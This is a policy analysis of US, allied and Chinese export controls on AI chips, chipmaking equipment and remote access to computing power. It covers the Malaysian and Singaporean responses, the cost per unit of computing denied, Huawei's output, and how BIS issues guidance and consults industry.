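US and allied controls differ most on services. An American engineer needs a licence to help an advanced chip plant in China, because BIS reasons that such work could support weapons of mass destruction. Allied governments do not interpret their own weapons rules that way, so a Dutch engineer can generally do the same job unless it involves sending listed parts or technology. South Korea has partly made up for this difference with its industrial technology law, which it has used to stop companies transferring valuable know-how to China even when no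 weapons were involved.

None of these allied export laws normally covers renting out computing power. EU law covers controlled software and technology that a company sends electronically or makes available online, but a customer who only rents chips receives neither. A French cloud company could rent 3,000 H100s in Paris to a laboratory in Beijing without a French licence, but it would still need an American one under BIS's remote access rule.

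### Countries that host data centres

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). It has its own permit system under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. In July 2025 it began requiring companies to notify the government at least 30 days before exporting or transshipping high-performance AI chips of American origin.

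Officials learn about declared departures from that requirement, but they also need to know which chips arrived. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia could not enforce the American rules without knowing who the importers were. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he had asked Washington for the names. The new American rule should give Washington most of these names. Foreign buyers will appear on licence applications, and American companies must file monthly reports to use their exemption, as Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. ECRA generally keeps licence information confidential, but the US government can release it if it decides that this is in the national interest.

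Malaysia has otherwise been fairly cooperative. It told all 117 of its approved data-centre projects to comply with the American rule and ordered them not to deal with Megaspeed or the six companies BIS blacklisted with it. It also plans to review AI chip shipments with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). But Johari wants shipping manifests before accusing anyone of re-exporting chips.

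Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's objection to limits on other investors, as quoted in The Straits Times, was mostly about chips that companies make in Malaysia. He would let the United States require American firms there to export their chips only to America, but would not accept the same limit on Chinese firms producing for their own market. The November rule concerns chips that go into Malaysian data centres, so his answer does not show how far he would resist it.

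Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but acts against companies that break its own laws. Tham (2026), in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, describes the Megaspeed case. Singapore's police and customs investigated possible false declarations from February 2025, and in June they let American officials inspect the company's goods and documents. Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, received a warning for giving police inaccurate information and may not re-enter the country. This approach depends on someone lying to a supplier or an official, because a smuggler who told the truth about a shipment might break only American law.

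Singapore has less at stake in the chip trade than Nvidia's accounts suggest. In 2025 Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but companies there used only 1% of its chips. Most of the other chips counted in that revenue went directly to other countries. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could manage a fall in shipments passing through and was more concerned about chips for local users. His government is now discussing "trusted access" for those users with Washington.

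BIS had already required licences for advanced AI chips going to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia since October 2023, so the five-country requirement did not change their position. The remote access rule does apply to them, and could stop an operator in Abu Dhabi from selling spare capacity to Chinese customers. The Emirates also have a 2021 law that requires permits for dual-use goods, but their promises to the US government probably constrain them more.

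### China's export controls

China has built a system much like the American one. Its 2020 Export Control Law lets officials require licenses for unlisted items whose end use could endanger "national security or national interests", terms the law leaves largely undefined. An October 2024 regulation added a list of restricted foreign buyers. CSIS concludes that China now has broader powers than any of America's allies.

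China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and some chipmaking machines. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium. That requirement is still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

In October 2025 China announced controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign products made with Chinese material. A foreign-made magnet could have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% of its value. The usual American threshold for foreign goods with American content is 25%, though BIS sets much lower ones for some chip technology. China also planned to decide case by case whether to license rare earths for making advanced chips. It suspended these measures after trade talks with the United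 States. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the pause now runs to 10 January 2027.

**Gallium, germanium and antimony.** Chipmakers use gallium and germanium in some specialised chips. China has required export licences for both metals since 2023, and in December 2024 it banned most sales of them, and of antimony, to the United States. It has suspended that ban until 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China still bans sales of any dual-use item to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

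China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In 2020 officials added personalised recommendation algorithms and several language technologies. This gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's American business, since the app depends on its recommendation algorithm. If China decides to restrict its open-weight models, adding them to the catalogue would be an obvious way to do it.

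Chinese regulators can review the technology that operators of critical infrastructure buy for security risks. In May 2023 they decided that products from Micron, the American memory maker, posed such a risk and told those operators to stop buying them. China can also put a foreign company on its Unreliable Entity List and bar it from trading with or investing in China. It could use either power to punish a supplier for obeying American export controls.

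China also limits imports of Nvidia chips that the United States is willing to sell. In July 2026 officials told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why. The total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August.

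By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, two people told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). That is 15 times as many as Grunewald estimates had reached China. Beijing's import policy currently seems to limit China's supply of H200s more than Washington's export policy does. Chinese officials want to avoid depending on American technology and to protect the market for domestic chips, even though this leaves their AI companies with less computing power.

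According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), China requires companies to keep most of their American-licensed H200s outside the mainland. Those chips may now fall under the remote access rule. If so, a Chinese company that keeps an H200 in Malaysia could need US permission to use it there and Chinese permission to bring it to the mainland.

China threatened countermeasures the day after BIS released the remote access rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction". The same complaint applies to China's own suspended controls on foreign magnets. A week later, Beijing extended its suspension of the gallium ban.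 The short extensions let China avoid an immediate escalation, and it could still restore both sets of controls in January.

### When one country restricts and another sells

Suppose only two countries, A and B, make a machine that Chinese chip factories need. The factories want 100 machines a year at $10 million each, and normally buy 60 from A and 40 from B. A then bans sales to these factories. B can build 30 extra machines in the first year and 60 extra a year from the second.

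| Policy | Machines China receives | A's sales | B's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither restricts | 100 | $600 million | $400 million |
| Only A restricts, first year | 70 | None | $700 million |
| Only A restricts, later years | 100 | None | $1 billion |
| Both restrict | None | None | None |

Country A's ban costs it $600 million a year and delays 30 machines by about a year. The ban also makes country B less willing to join, because joining would cost B $1 billion a year once it has taken over A's customers, compared with $400 million a year at the start.

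The effect of one country's export ban on a machine depends on whether another country supplies a good substitute. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so a Dutch export ban on them works without help from Japan. For many other machines, the three main supplier countries (the United States, Japan and the Netherlands) need to act together.

Governments that coordinate their controls also need to act at the same time. The Netherlands and Japan announced in March 2023 that they would follow the American controls of October 2022, but Japan's rules took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies used the delay to stock up. Their imports of chipmaking equipment in June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023, and most came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that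 CSIS cites.

A company can also move production out of a country that restricts exports. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for sales of several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries. This was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule.

### Multilateral lists, supplier groups and extraterritorial rules

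If every Wassenaar member adopts the same control, one member does not gain from another's restraint. But all members must agree to a new control, so Russia, which is a member, can block a proposal. Members normally add items only once a year, and CSIS estimates that a new item can take up to three years, by which time Nvidia would usually have released another generation of chips. The arrangement also forbids controls directed against a particular state, so it cannot produce a control aimed at China. It is better suited to technologies that change slowly and that most members agree are dangerous.

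Some governments now use an informal approach known as "Wassenaar minus one", in which like-minded members adopt the same controls under their own laws without waiting for Russia to agree. This is faster, but each government still decides when its controls start and which licences to approve.

A smaller group can concentrate on the countries that make the product. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached such a deal on chipmaking equipment in early 2023. Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, told the Senate that the deal had three gaps: it did not restrict Dutch or Japanese citizens' work in Chinese plants, sales to named companies, or supplies for China's own equipment makers. The United States also generally presumed it would refuse license applications, while Japan did not.

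Pax Silica, a December 2025 US-led declaration on AI supply chains, has more members but does not create a shared control list. Membership gave Singapore little protection from American controls, since BIS named it as a diversion risk less than a year after it signed.

The United States can also apply its export rules to another country's machines without that country's consent if the machines contain American technology. When it extended its rules to South Korean memory and equipment in December 2024, it offered a possible exemption if South Korea adopted equivalent controls. The Match Act, one of the three chip bills in the annual defence bill, would use similar pressure. As introduced, the Act would give allies a deadline to match American equipment controls and extend American rules to the companies of allies that missed it.

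Extraterritorial rules take effect quickly, but they give foreign companies a reason to remove American parts from their products. They can also leave a company needing export permission from two foreign governments. If China restores its October 2025 controls, a South Korean manufacturer could need China's permission to sell a magnet to an American customer and America's permission to sell memory chips to a Chinese one.

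For chipmaking equipment, the best of these options is an agreement among the few supplier countries, provided it covers servicing and named buyers and takes effect on the same day everywhere. The threat of extraterritorial rules can help get a reluctant government to join. But allies also need to trust that Washington will keep its commitments. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American policy has been too inconsistent for them to plan around.

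Supplier agreements are harder to arrange for cloud computing, because a customer can choose among data centres in dozens of countries. Chatham House recommends that allies combine limits on computing power with checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud. It warns that if each country writes its own rules, people will evade controls by exploiting the differences. Most allied governments would need new legislation to take part, since their export laws don't cover the rental of computing power.

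## Analysis and guidance before a control takes effect

Before restricting a chip or service, officials can estimate what the restriction will achieve and tell companies how to comply. American law requires such an estimate for only some technologies, and companies have waited as long as a year for BIS to explain what a rule means.

### What officials need to work out

| Subject | What officials examine | What they should learn |
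|---|---|---|
| Threat and aim | Who might misuse the technology, and how | A result that someone can check later |
| Supply chain | Makers, sellers and resellers at each stage | Where the target depends on the fewest suppliers |
| Foreign availability | The quality, price and output of rival products | How much the target could still buy |
| Evasion and substitution | Past smuggling, and ways to redesign or rent the product | Which gaps to close before announcing the control |
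| Cost at home | Sales, profits and research budgets | What the control costs for each result it achieves |
| Allies | Their suppliers, laws and commercial interests | Whether they will match the control or take the sales |
| Enforcement | Licensing staff, inspectors and customs data | How many applications and checks the agency can handle |
| Review | Data that officials will collect once the control starts | When to keep, change or end it |

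In its remote access rule of November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the threat in some detail, saying that Chinese companies could use rented American chips to train models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or disinformation. It states its aim more loosely, as undermining those companies' ability to use large amounts of computing power remotely. A checkable aim would include a number and a date, such as keeping the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad below the equivalent of 200,000 H100s until the end of 2027.

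Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for treating Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as diversion risks, and that it doesn't specify how officials will measure success. BIS may hold evidence that it can't publish, but a listed country could learn from even a short summary what it has to change to come off the list.

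Outside researchers can supply some of the missing data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an open database that uses customs and production figures to estimate where the world's AI chips are. If a country imports far more chips than its data centres could run, officials have a reason to investigate before they write a rule.

The staff who will run a licensing system usually know best how many applications it can handle, but BIS announced that the remote access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS now has to process applications for five more countries and from data centres anywhere that serve large Chinese customers. In 2023, researchers at CNAS reported that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. A backlog would delay honest buyers without affecting smugglers, who never apply.

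### The tests in section 1758

Section 1758 of ECRA comes closest to making this analysis a legal duty. It tells the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and to take three things into account:

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology
- how a control might affect its development in the United States
- how well a control would limit its spread to other countries

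Officials can use classified intelligence, public information, reviews of foreign investments and the views of an advisory committee. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. The resulting control must require a licence at least for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. The State Department must then propose the technology for the multilateral lists. If the other governments have not adopted it after three years, officials can decide whether the United States should keep the control on its own.

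BIS began this process for AI in November 2018 with a notice requesting comments on 14 broad categories of technology. The AI category included neural networks, computer vision, speech processing, AI chips and AI cloud technologies. A control on neural networks in general would have failed all three tests. Universities around the world taught the methods and researchers published the code, so a licence requirement would have hampered American laboratories while doing little to keep the technology from others.

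The AI control that followed in January 2020 was very narrow. It covered software specially designed to train a neural network to find objects, such as vehicles or houses, in satellite images and similar data. It applied only if the software also performed four listed functions, including providing a graphical interface for picking out examples of the object. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. BIS put the software in 0Y521, the holding category, where a control lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry.

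A control this narrow does little harm to other research, but a developer can avoid it by leaving out one of the four functions, as Nvidia avoided the first chip limit by slowing the A800's connections to other chips. The process was also slow, and in 2022 BIS stopped labelling each technology as either "emerging" or "foundational" because arguments over the label delayed controls.

BIS issued its main chip controls under ECRA's general powers, so it did not have to apply the tests in section 1758. ECRA also lets BIS change its rules without asking for comments first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) relies on that exemption. It concerns the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to any company they own at least half of. Applied Materials, the equipment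 maker, told investors that the rule would cut its revenue by about $600 million in the following financial year. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, after trade talks with China.

BIS has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, the day China's pause on its new rare-earth controls also ends. The matching dates suggest that the rule's future will depend on diplomacy rather than on evidence about its effects. BIS classed the extension as "not significant" under the executive order that requires agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, so it did not have to estimate the extension's costs or benefits.

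### Could Huawei replace Nvidia?

The EAR contain a formal test of foreign availability. The rival product must come from outside the United States, match the American one in quality, actually be available to the target country, and exist in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. A company that believes a product meets all four conditions can ask BIS for an assessment. For AI chips, the main candidate is Huawei's Ascend series.

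Huawei's Ascend chips fall well short of Nvidia's in quality. According to Epoch AI, the newest, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950. Huawei partly compensates by wiring more chips together, up to 384 in one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's.

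However, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory offers the same memory speed per dollar as the B300 at the prices Epoch AI assumes ($20,000 for the Ascend and $40,000 for the B300). The Huawei chip may therefore be a reasonable substitute for running a chatbot, where memory is often the limit. An assessment based only on TPP would not show this.

Quantity is the larger problem for Huawei. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output will equal about 23 million H100s. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips is roughly 25 times that of Huawei's.

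Few of Huawei's Ascend chips are available outside China. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off international sales. For now, a Malaysian data centre that cannot get Nvidia chips is unlikely to get Ascends either. That weakens the argument that every refused sale gives Huawei a customer, though the argument could become stronger again if Huawei's output grows.

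Huawei's output depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers can make in 2028, and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte:

11 × 9 = 99

With only Chinese memory, Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. If it also smuggled in ten times China's entire domestic supply, it would have 11 times as much memory and reach about 11%. These forecasts depend on Nvidia keeping to its own schedule, but they suggest that even a widely evaded memory control would leave Huawei far behind.

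Buyers can weaken a control by stockpiling before it takes effect. Epoch AI attributes about 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips to Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled by the end of 2024 and to memory smuggled in 2025. Each chip is equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, so together they equal about 327,000 H100s, more than a third of Huawei's output for the year. The weeks that BIS gave suppliers to comply with its memory rule probably contributed to the stockpile.

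A foreign availability assessment also goes out of date. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 memory will limit Huawei less and the weakness of its individual chips will limit it more. Controls on chipmaking machines would then matter more than controls on memory, so 2028 would be a sensible date to review both.

### The cost of each unit denied

Officials can combine these estimates in a simple calculation. Suppose they are choosing between a narrow control that blocks sales of only the best chips to a rival country and a broad one that also blocks older chips, which the country's own factories can match more easily. The numbers here are illustrative.

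| | Narrow control | Broad control |
|---|---|---|
| Units of computing power blocked | 60 | 100 |
| Replaced by extra domestic chips | 5 | 30 |
| Replaced by smuggling | 10 | 15 |
| **Units denied** | **45** | **55** |
| Profit that domestic companies lose | $4.5 billion | $11 billion |
| **Cost per unit denied** | **$100 million** | **$200 million** |

The broad control costs twice as much per unit denied on average, but the cost of the additional units matters more. Officials who already have the narrow control would pay another $6.5 billion to deny another 10 units, or $650 million each. They might still think this worthwhile, since the table does not include the value of denying a unit. But hiring more inspectors to reduce smuggling under the narrow control would be a better use of money if it denied another 10 units for less than $6.5 billion.

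The second row should include only *extra* domestic chips, because chips that Huawei would have made and sold without the control do not replace anything. While memory limits its output, Huawei can't make many more chips even if the control increases demand for them, so the true figure for 2026 may be small. Smuggled and rented chips have probably replaced far more, given Grunewald's estimate that they supply almost half of China's AI computing power. A real calculation would need a separate row for rented chips.

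The result also changes over time, because a broad control guarantees customers for the rival's chipmakers, who can spend the revenue on new factories. If domestic chips replaced 60 of the 100 units after four years, the broad control would deny only 25 units, and the cost per unit denied would rise to $440 million.

Estimates of lost profit are also easy to get wrong, because the loss depends on whether the company has spare capacity. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, it loses little if it is barred from selling a chip in China, because another customer will buy it, while a company with spare capacity loses the whole sale.

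### What controls have cost American companies

The most thorough measurements come from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024). They identified 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes that BIS had put on the Entity List or two related lists, and matched the names with a database of business relationships to find their American suppliers. They then compared these suppliers with similar companies in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

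The share-price analysis covered 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when BIS listed a customer of one or more of 156 American suppliers. In the 20 trading days after the announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% more than the market and other standard factors would predict. The losses averaged about $857 million per supplier and totaled about $130 billion.

The researchers also followed suppliers for three years before and after a listing. Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%, relative to similar companies. Banks lent them less and charged them more. The suppliers' spending on buildings and equipment did not fall significantly, which suggests they still expected to grow in the long run.

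Over the three years, the suppliers generally did not replace the customers they lost in China with new ones in the United States or allied countries. They also pulled back from Chinese companies that BIS had not listed, ending 50% to 75% more of these relationships and starting 60% to 68% fewer new ones with Chinese customers. The researchers think suppliers feared future controls, or feared that an unlisted customer would pass their products to a listed one.

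The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing suppliers outside the United States gained revenue, especially those in US-allied countries, as one would expect when one country restricts sales and another does not.

The $130 billion does not measure the cost of the AI chip controls, because most of the listings came before October 2022 and many of the customers were telecoms and electronics companies. A fall in market value also reflects investors' guesses about future profits, and may include fear of restrictions that never came. For the estimates of revenue and jobs, the researchers dropped 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. This could overstate the harm somewhat, though they report similar but less precise results with every case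 included.

In a separate study, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that American investment funds with more money in affected suppliers earned lower returns and fluctuated more in value.

AI chip companies have also published some of their losses. After the government began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it could no longer use, and AMD warned of charges of up to $800 million. Nvidia's revenue that quarter was still $44 billion, 69% more than a year earlier. Nvidia had more demand elsewhere than most of the suppliers in the New York study.

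Many critics worry more about the effect on research. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, models how four degrees of separation from China, up to a complete export ban, would affect American chip companies' revenue, research spending and jobs. The reasoning is that companies pay for research out of sales, so if they spend 18% of revenue on it, losing $10 billion of sales would remove $1.8 billion of research a year. The forecast depends on how many sales the modeller assumes companies will lose for good. The New York study's main results do not include research spending, so they cannot be used to check this forecast.

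A control can be worthwhile even if its costs are heavy. Crosignani and colleagues cite theoretical work in which broad restrictions on chips leave the restricting country better off overall, but they note that nobody has published a comprehensive comparison of the costs and benefits of the actual controls.

### Whether the controls slow Chinese AI

Nobody outside China knows exactly how much computing power it has. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) note that published estimates of its data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They count over 24 gigawatts across more than 1,000 sites, which is more than 40% of the United States' 56 gigawatts. But their figure includes data centres that run websites and store files, and a gigawatt of older chips does less computing than a gigawatt of new ones.

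Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, took a closer look at one campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI:

1. They bought high-resolution satellite images and counted the cooling units on each building. AI servers produce far more heat than ordinary ones, so buildings with little cooling probably hold few AI chips.
2. From the size and number of the units, they estimated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to AI equipment.
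3. They looked for signs of use, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans, and concluded that three of the four were running.
4. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month delay for installation, to work out which chips were inside: about 105,000 of the Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B.

The result is the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth as much as Colossus 2. The researchers searched for larger sites in China and found two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. The fourth step is the weakest, because satellite images can't show which chips are in a building. An estimate for one campus also doesn't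 cover the chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

Supporters see this gap as evidence that the controls work. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that China's shortage will get worse as its demand for computing power grows. It calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given the country more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Huawei's decision to keep its chips in China fits this view. So does DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's statement in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

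CFR overstates one point when it says that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, that increase would take Huawei from 880,000 H100-equivalents to 88 million, almost four times what Nvidia will make in 2026.

Sceptics point to the models Chinese companies have built despite the controls. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit these companies' computing power but notes that DeepSeek still released a highly competitive model, helped by better memory management and synthetic training data. It adds that countries also compete on how quickly businesses adopt AI, for which smaller models are often good enough. CEPA cites research which found that controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations". On this view, the controls led Chinese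 engineers to use scarce resources more efficiently and gave them a reason to stop buying American technology.

The innovation study covers a period before the AI chip controls, when a manufacturer could often design around a missing part. Designing around a missing extreme ultraviolet lithography machine is much harder. DeepSeek's efficiency is a better argument, but DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American laboratories can adopt them and apply them to far more chips.

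Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Chips are an input to AI and models are an output, so China can have far fewer chips yet models that are only a little behind. Strong evidence shows that controls have reduced China's supply of computing power. How much better Chinese models would be without the controls is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened. The controls may also affect the quality of a laboratory's best model less than they affect how many people can use it, how many experiments researchers can run and how much the laboratory charges. Officials could track those figures in an annual review, along with the price of smuggled Nvidia chips in China, which should rise if enforcement improves.

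### How BIS explains its rules

Companies have to turn a rule into instructions for their sales staff. To help them, BIS publishes several kinds of documents explaining how it interprets the law, though these documents cannot change the law itself.

**Question-and-answer documents** deal with problems that many companies share, and are most useful on the day a rule takes effect. BIS restricted Americans' work at advanced chip plants in China from 12 October 2022 but did not publish its answers until 28 October. In between, the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving any customers in China. The answers then explained that the restriction did not cover clerical and administrative work.

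**Red-flag lists** describe warning signs, such as a customer who won't say what a product is for, an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, or a shipping company named as the final destination. An exporter that notices one has to ask questions until it finds an innocent explanation. If it can't find one, it should hold the order or go to BIS. An exporter that ignores a red flag may later have trouble denying that it had "knowledge" of a violation.

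The EAR give BIS 30 days to reply to a request for an advisory opinion. These opinions are more precise than general documents, but the requester's competitors may never see one unless BIS publishes it, and opinions can become outdated. The cloud industry was still relying on opinions from 2009 and 2014 when the remote access rule came out.

Good guidance also protects lawful trade. Some of the American suppliers in the New York study who dropped unlisted Chinese customers might have kept them if they had known what checks BIS would accept.

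### The notices of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also published three pieces of guidance.

One document listed red flags for AI chip sales. Sellers should check whether a new customer dates from after the October 2022 controls, who its ultimate parent is, and whether its data centre has enough power and cooling to run the chips it has ordered. The power and cooling check might have exposed a buyer like OBON, in Bangkok.

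BIS also issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. The EAR forbid anyone to buy, sell, finance, use or service an item if they know that someone broke the rules in making or supplying it. BIS warned that Huawei had probably made its chips with American technology and without the necessary licence, so using them could be a violation. It had first announced that using the chips "anywhere in the world" violated American controls, but after China protested, BIS changed the announcement to a warning about the risks. Buyers who read both versions would have had difficulty telling whether BIS had changed its interpretation of the law or only the wording of its announcement.

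In the remaining notice, on AI training, BIS said exporters may need a licence if they know that a cloud company will use their chips to train a model for a Chinese customer and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It did not say that ordinary commercial training needed one.

The AI Diffusion Rule had folded the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into a worldwide one. BIS did not say whether the older requirement would still apply if it did not enforce the worldwide one. Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity from May 2025 about any part of the rule that repeated earlier guidance.

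BIS answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year later, that the sales did need a licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials denied there had ever been a gap. NTD reports that it is unclear how many chips suppliers exported in the meantime. A cautious supplier that refused such orders may have lost them to a competitor that read the law differently, and that competitor cannot be sure its sales were legal. BIS could have prevented both problems by adding a sentence about these sales in May 2025.

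### Were earlier deployments already illegal?

The remote access rule raised a similar question about past conduct, because in it BIS makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that Chinese companies were already using remotely. If BIS is right, some operators and their suppliers had been breaking the law before November 2026. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* states the opposite view, that earlier controls did not bar data centres from providing this access.

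BIS can point to the older rule, which it says required a licence to export advanced chips "for" an entity headquartered in China. "For" could mean more than delivery to that entity. If a Malaysian company orders 10,000 chips because Alibaba has agreed to rent all of them for five years, and Alibaba lends it the money, one could fairly say that the chips are for Alibaba. The May 2025 training notice had also warned companies about some remote uses.

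Several facts suggest that not all large rentals of computing power to Chinese companies needed a licence before the new rule. BIS's published opinions treated renting out computing power as something other than an export. The May 2025 notice covered only military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, which would be a strange limit if all large rentals to Chinese companies already needed a licence. The new rule calls the control a "logical extension of existing controls", which would have been unnecessary if those controls already applied. BIS also gave operators 90 days to get a licence for services they were already providing, although an agency can offer a grace period for conduct it considers illegal.

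The operators have the better case for ordinary rentals, where a data centre bought chips for a range of customers, including a Chinese company. But BIS has a better case when a Chinese company chose, financed and used all the chips, and the owner was little more than the nominal buyer.

If a past deployment was illegal, the supplier could face a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. For a sale of 2,000 H100s at $30,000 each, worth $60 million, the maximum would be $120 million. People and companies that had no part in the original sale could also be liable, under the same prohibition that BIS used against Huawei's chips. A bank that refinances the servers, an engineer who repairs them or an American cloud company that buys them second-hand could break the law if they know about the violation. Operators who want to give up their Chinese tenants and sell the chips, as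 the rule encourages, may therefore struggle to find a careful buyer.

An operator that is unsure whether its past business was legal can disclose it to BIS voluntarily. This usually reduces any penalty, but it gives BIS evidence about business that may have been legal. The operator can also apply for a licence to continue, but that risks drawing attention to what it did before. BIS could resolve much of this by publishing examples of deployments it considers illegal and promising not to pursue others. Operators will need licences 29 days after the comment period ends, so BIS has little time to do this.

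## How governments consult industry

American companies can raise concerns about export controls with officials in many ways, but officials are rarely required to answer. For example, a data-centre operator that finds the remote access rule unclear can send BIS a written comment until 19 January 2027. BIS does not have to reply, and the operator has to comply in the meantime.

### What American law requires

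Most federal agencies must publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones, or a court can strike down the rule. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, exempts most export controls from this procedure and from the court review that enforces it. Before changing the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the president must notify one committee in each house of Congress and explain the reasons for the change, but the section sets no minimum notice period.

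The main exception is section 1758, which covers emerging and foundational technologies and, in the text FindLaw reproduces, requires a comment period. BIS has no such duty when it changes a chip threshold under its general powers.

### The channels

| Channel | Who can take part | When | Must officials answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice or request for information | Anyone | Before officials have a draft | No |
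| Proposed rule | Anyone | After officials publish a draft, before it binds anyone | Not for most export controls |
| Interim final rule | Anyone | Usually after the rule takes effect | No |
| Technical advisory committee | Appointed members, and briefly the public | At scheduled meetings | No |
| Confidential briefing on a draft | Whoever officials invite | Before publication | No |
| Mandatory survey | Companies that officials select | At any time | No, but the companies must |
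| Talks over a licence | The applicant | While BIS considers the application | Yes, with reasons if BIS plans to refuse |

Officials use advance notices when they don't yet know what to control, as with the November 2018 notice on emerging technologies (Ambrose, 2018). They can still change direction easily at this stage, but companies have to guess what a rule might look like. A proposed rule gives companies actual wording to criticise. When BIS proposed its know-your-customer rule for cloud companies in January 2024, it allowed three months for comments.

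The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued most of its big AI chip controls as interim final rules. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), comments on the AI Diffusion Rule were due on 15 May 2025, the same day that companies generally had to start complying. A company that waited until the deadline to ask for a change would already have paid for a compliance system. However, when a rule is already in force, companies can report actual problems in their comments instead of predicting them. BIS can also issue a final rule without inviting comments first, as it did in November 2026 when it extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

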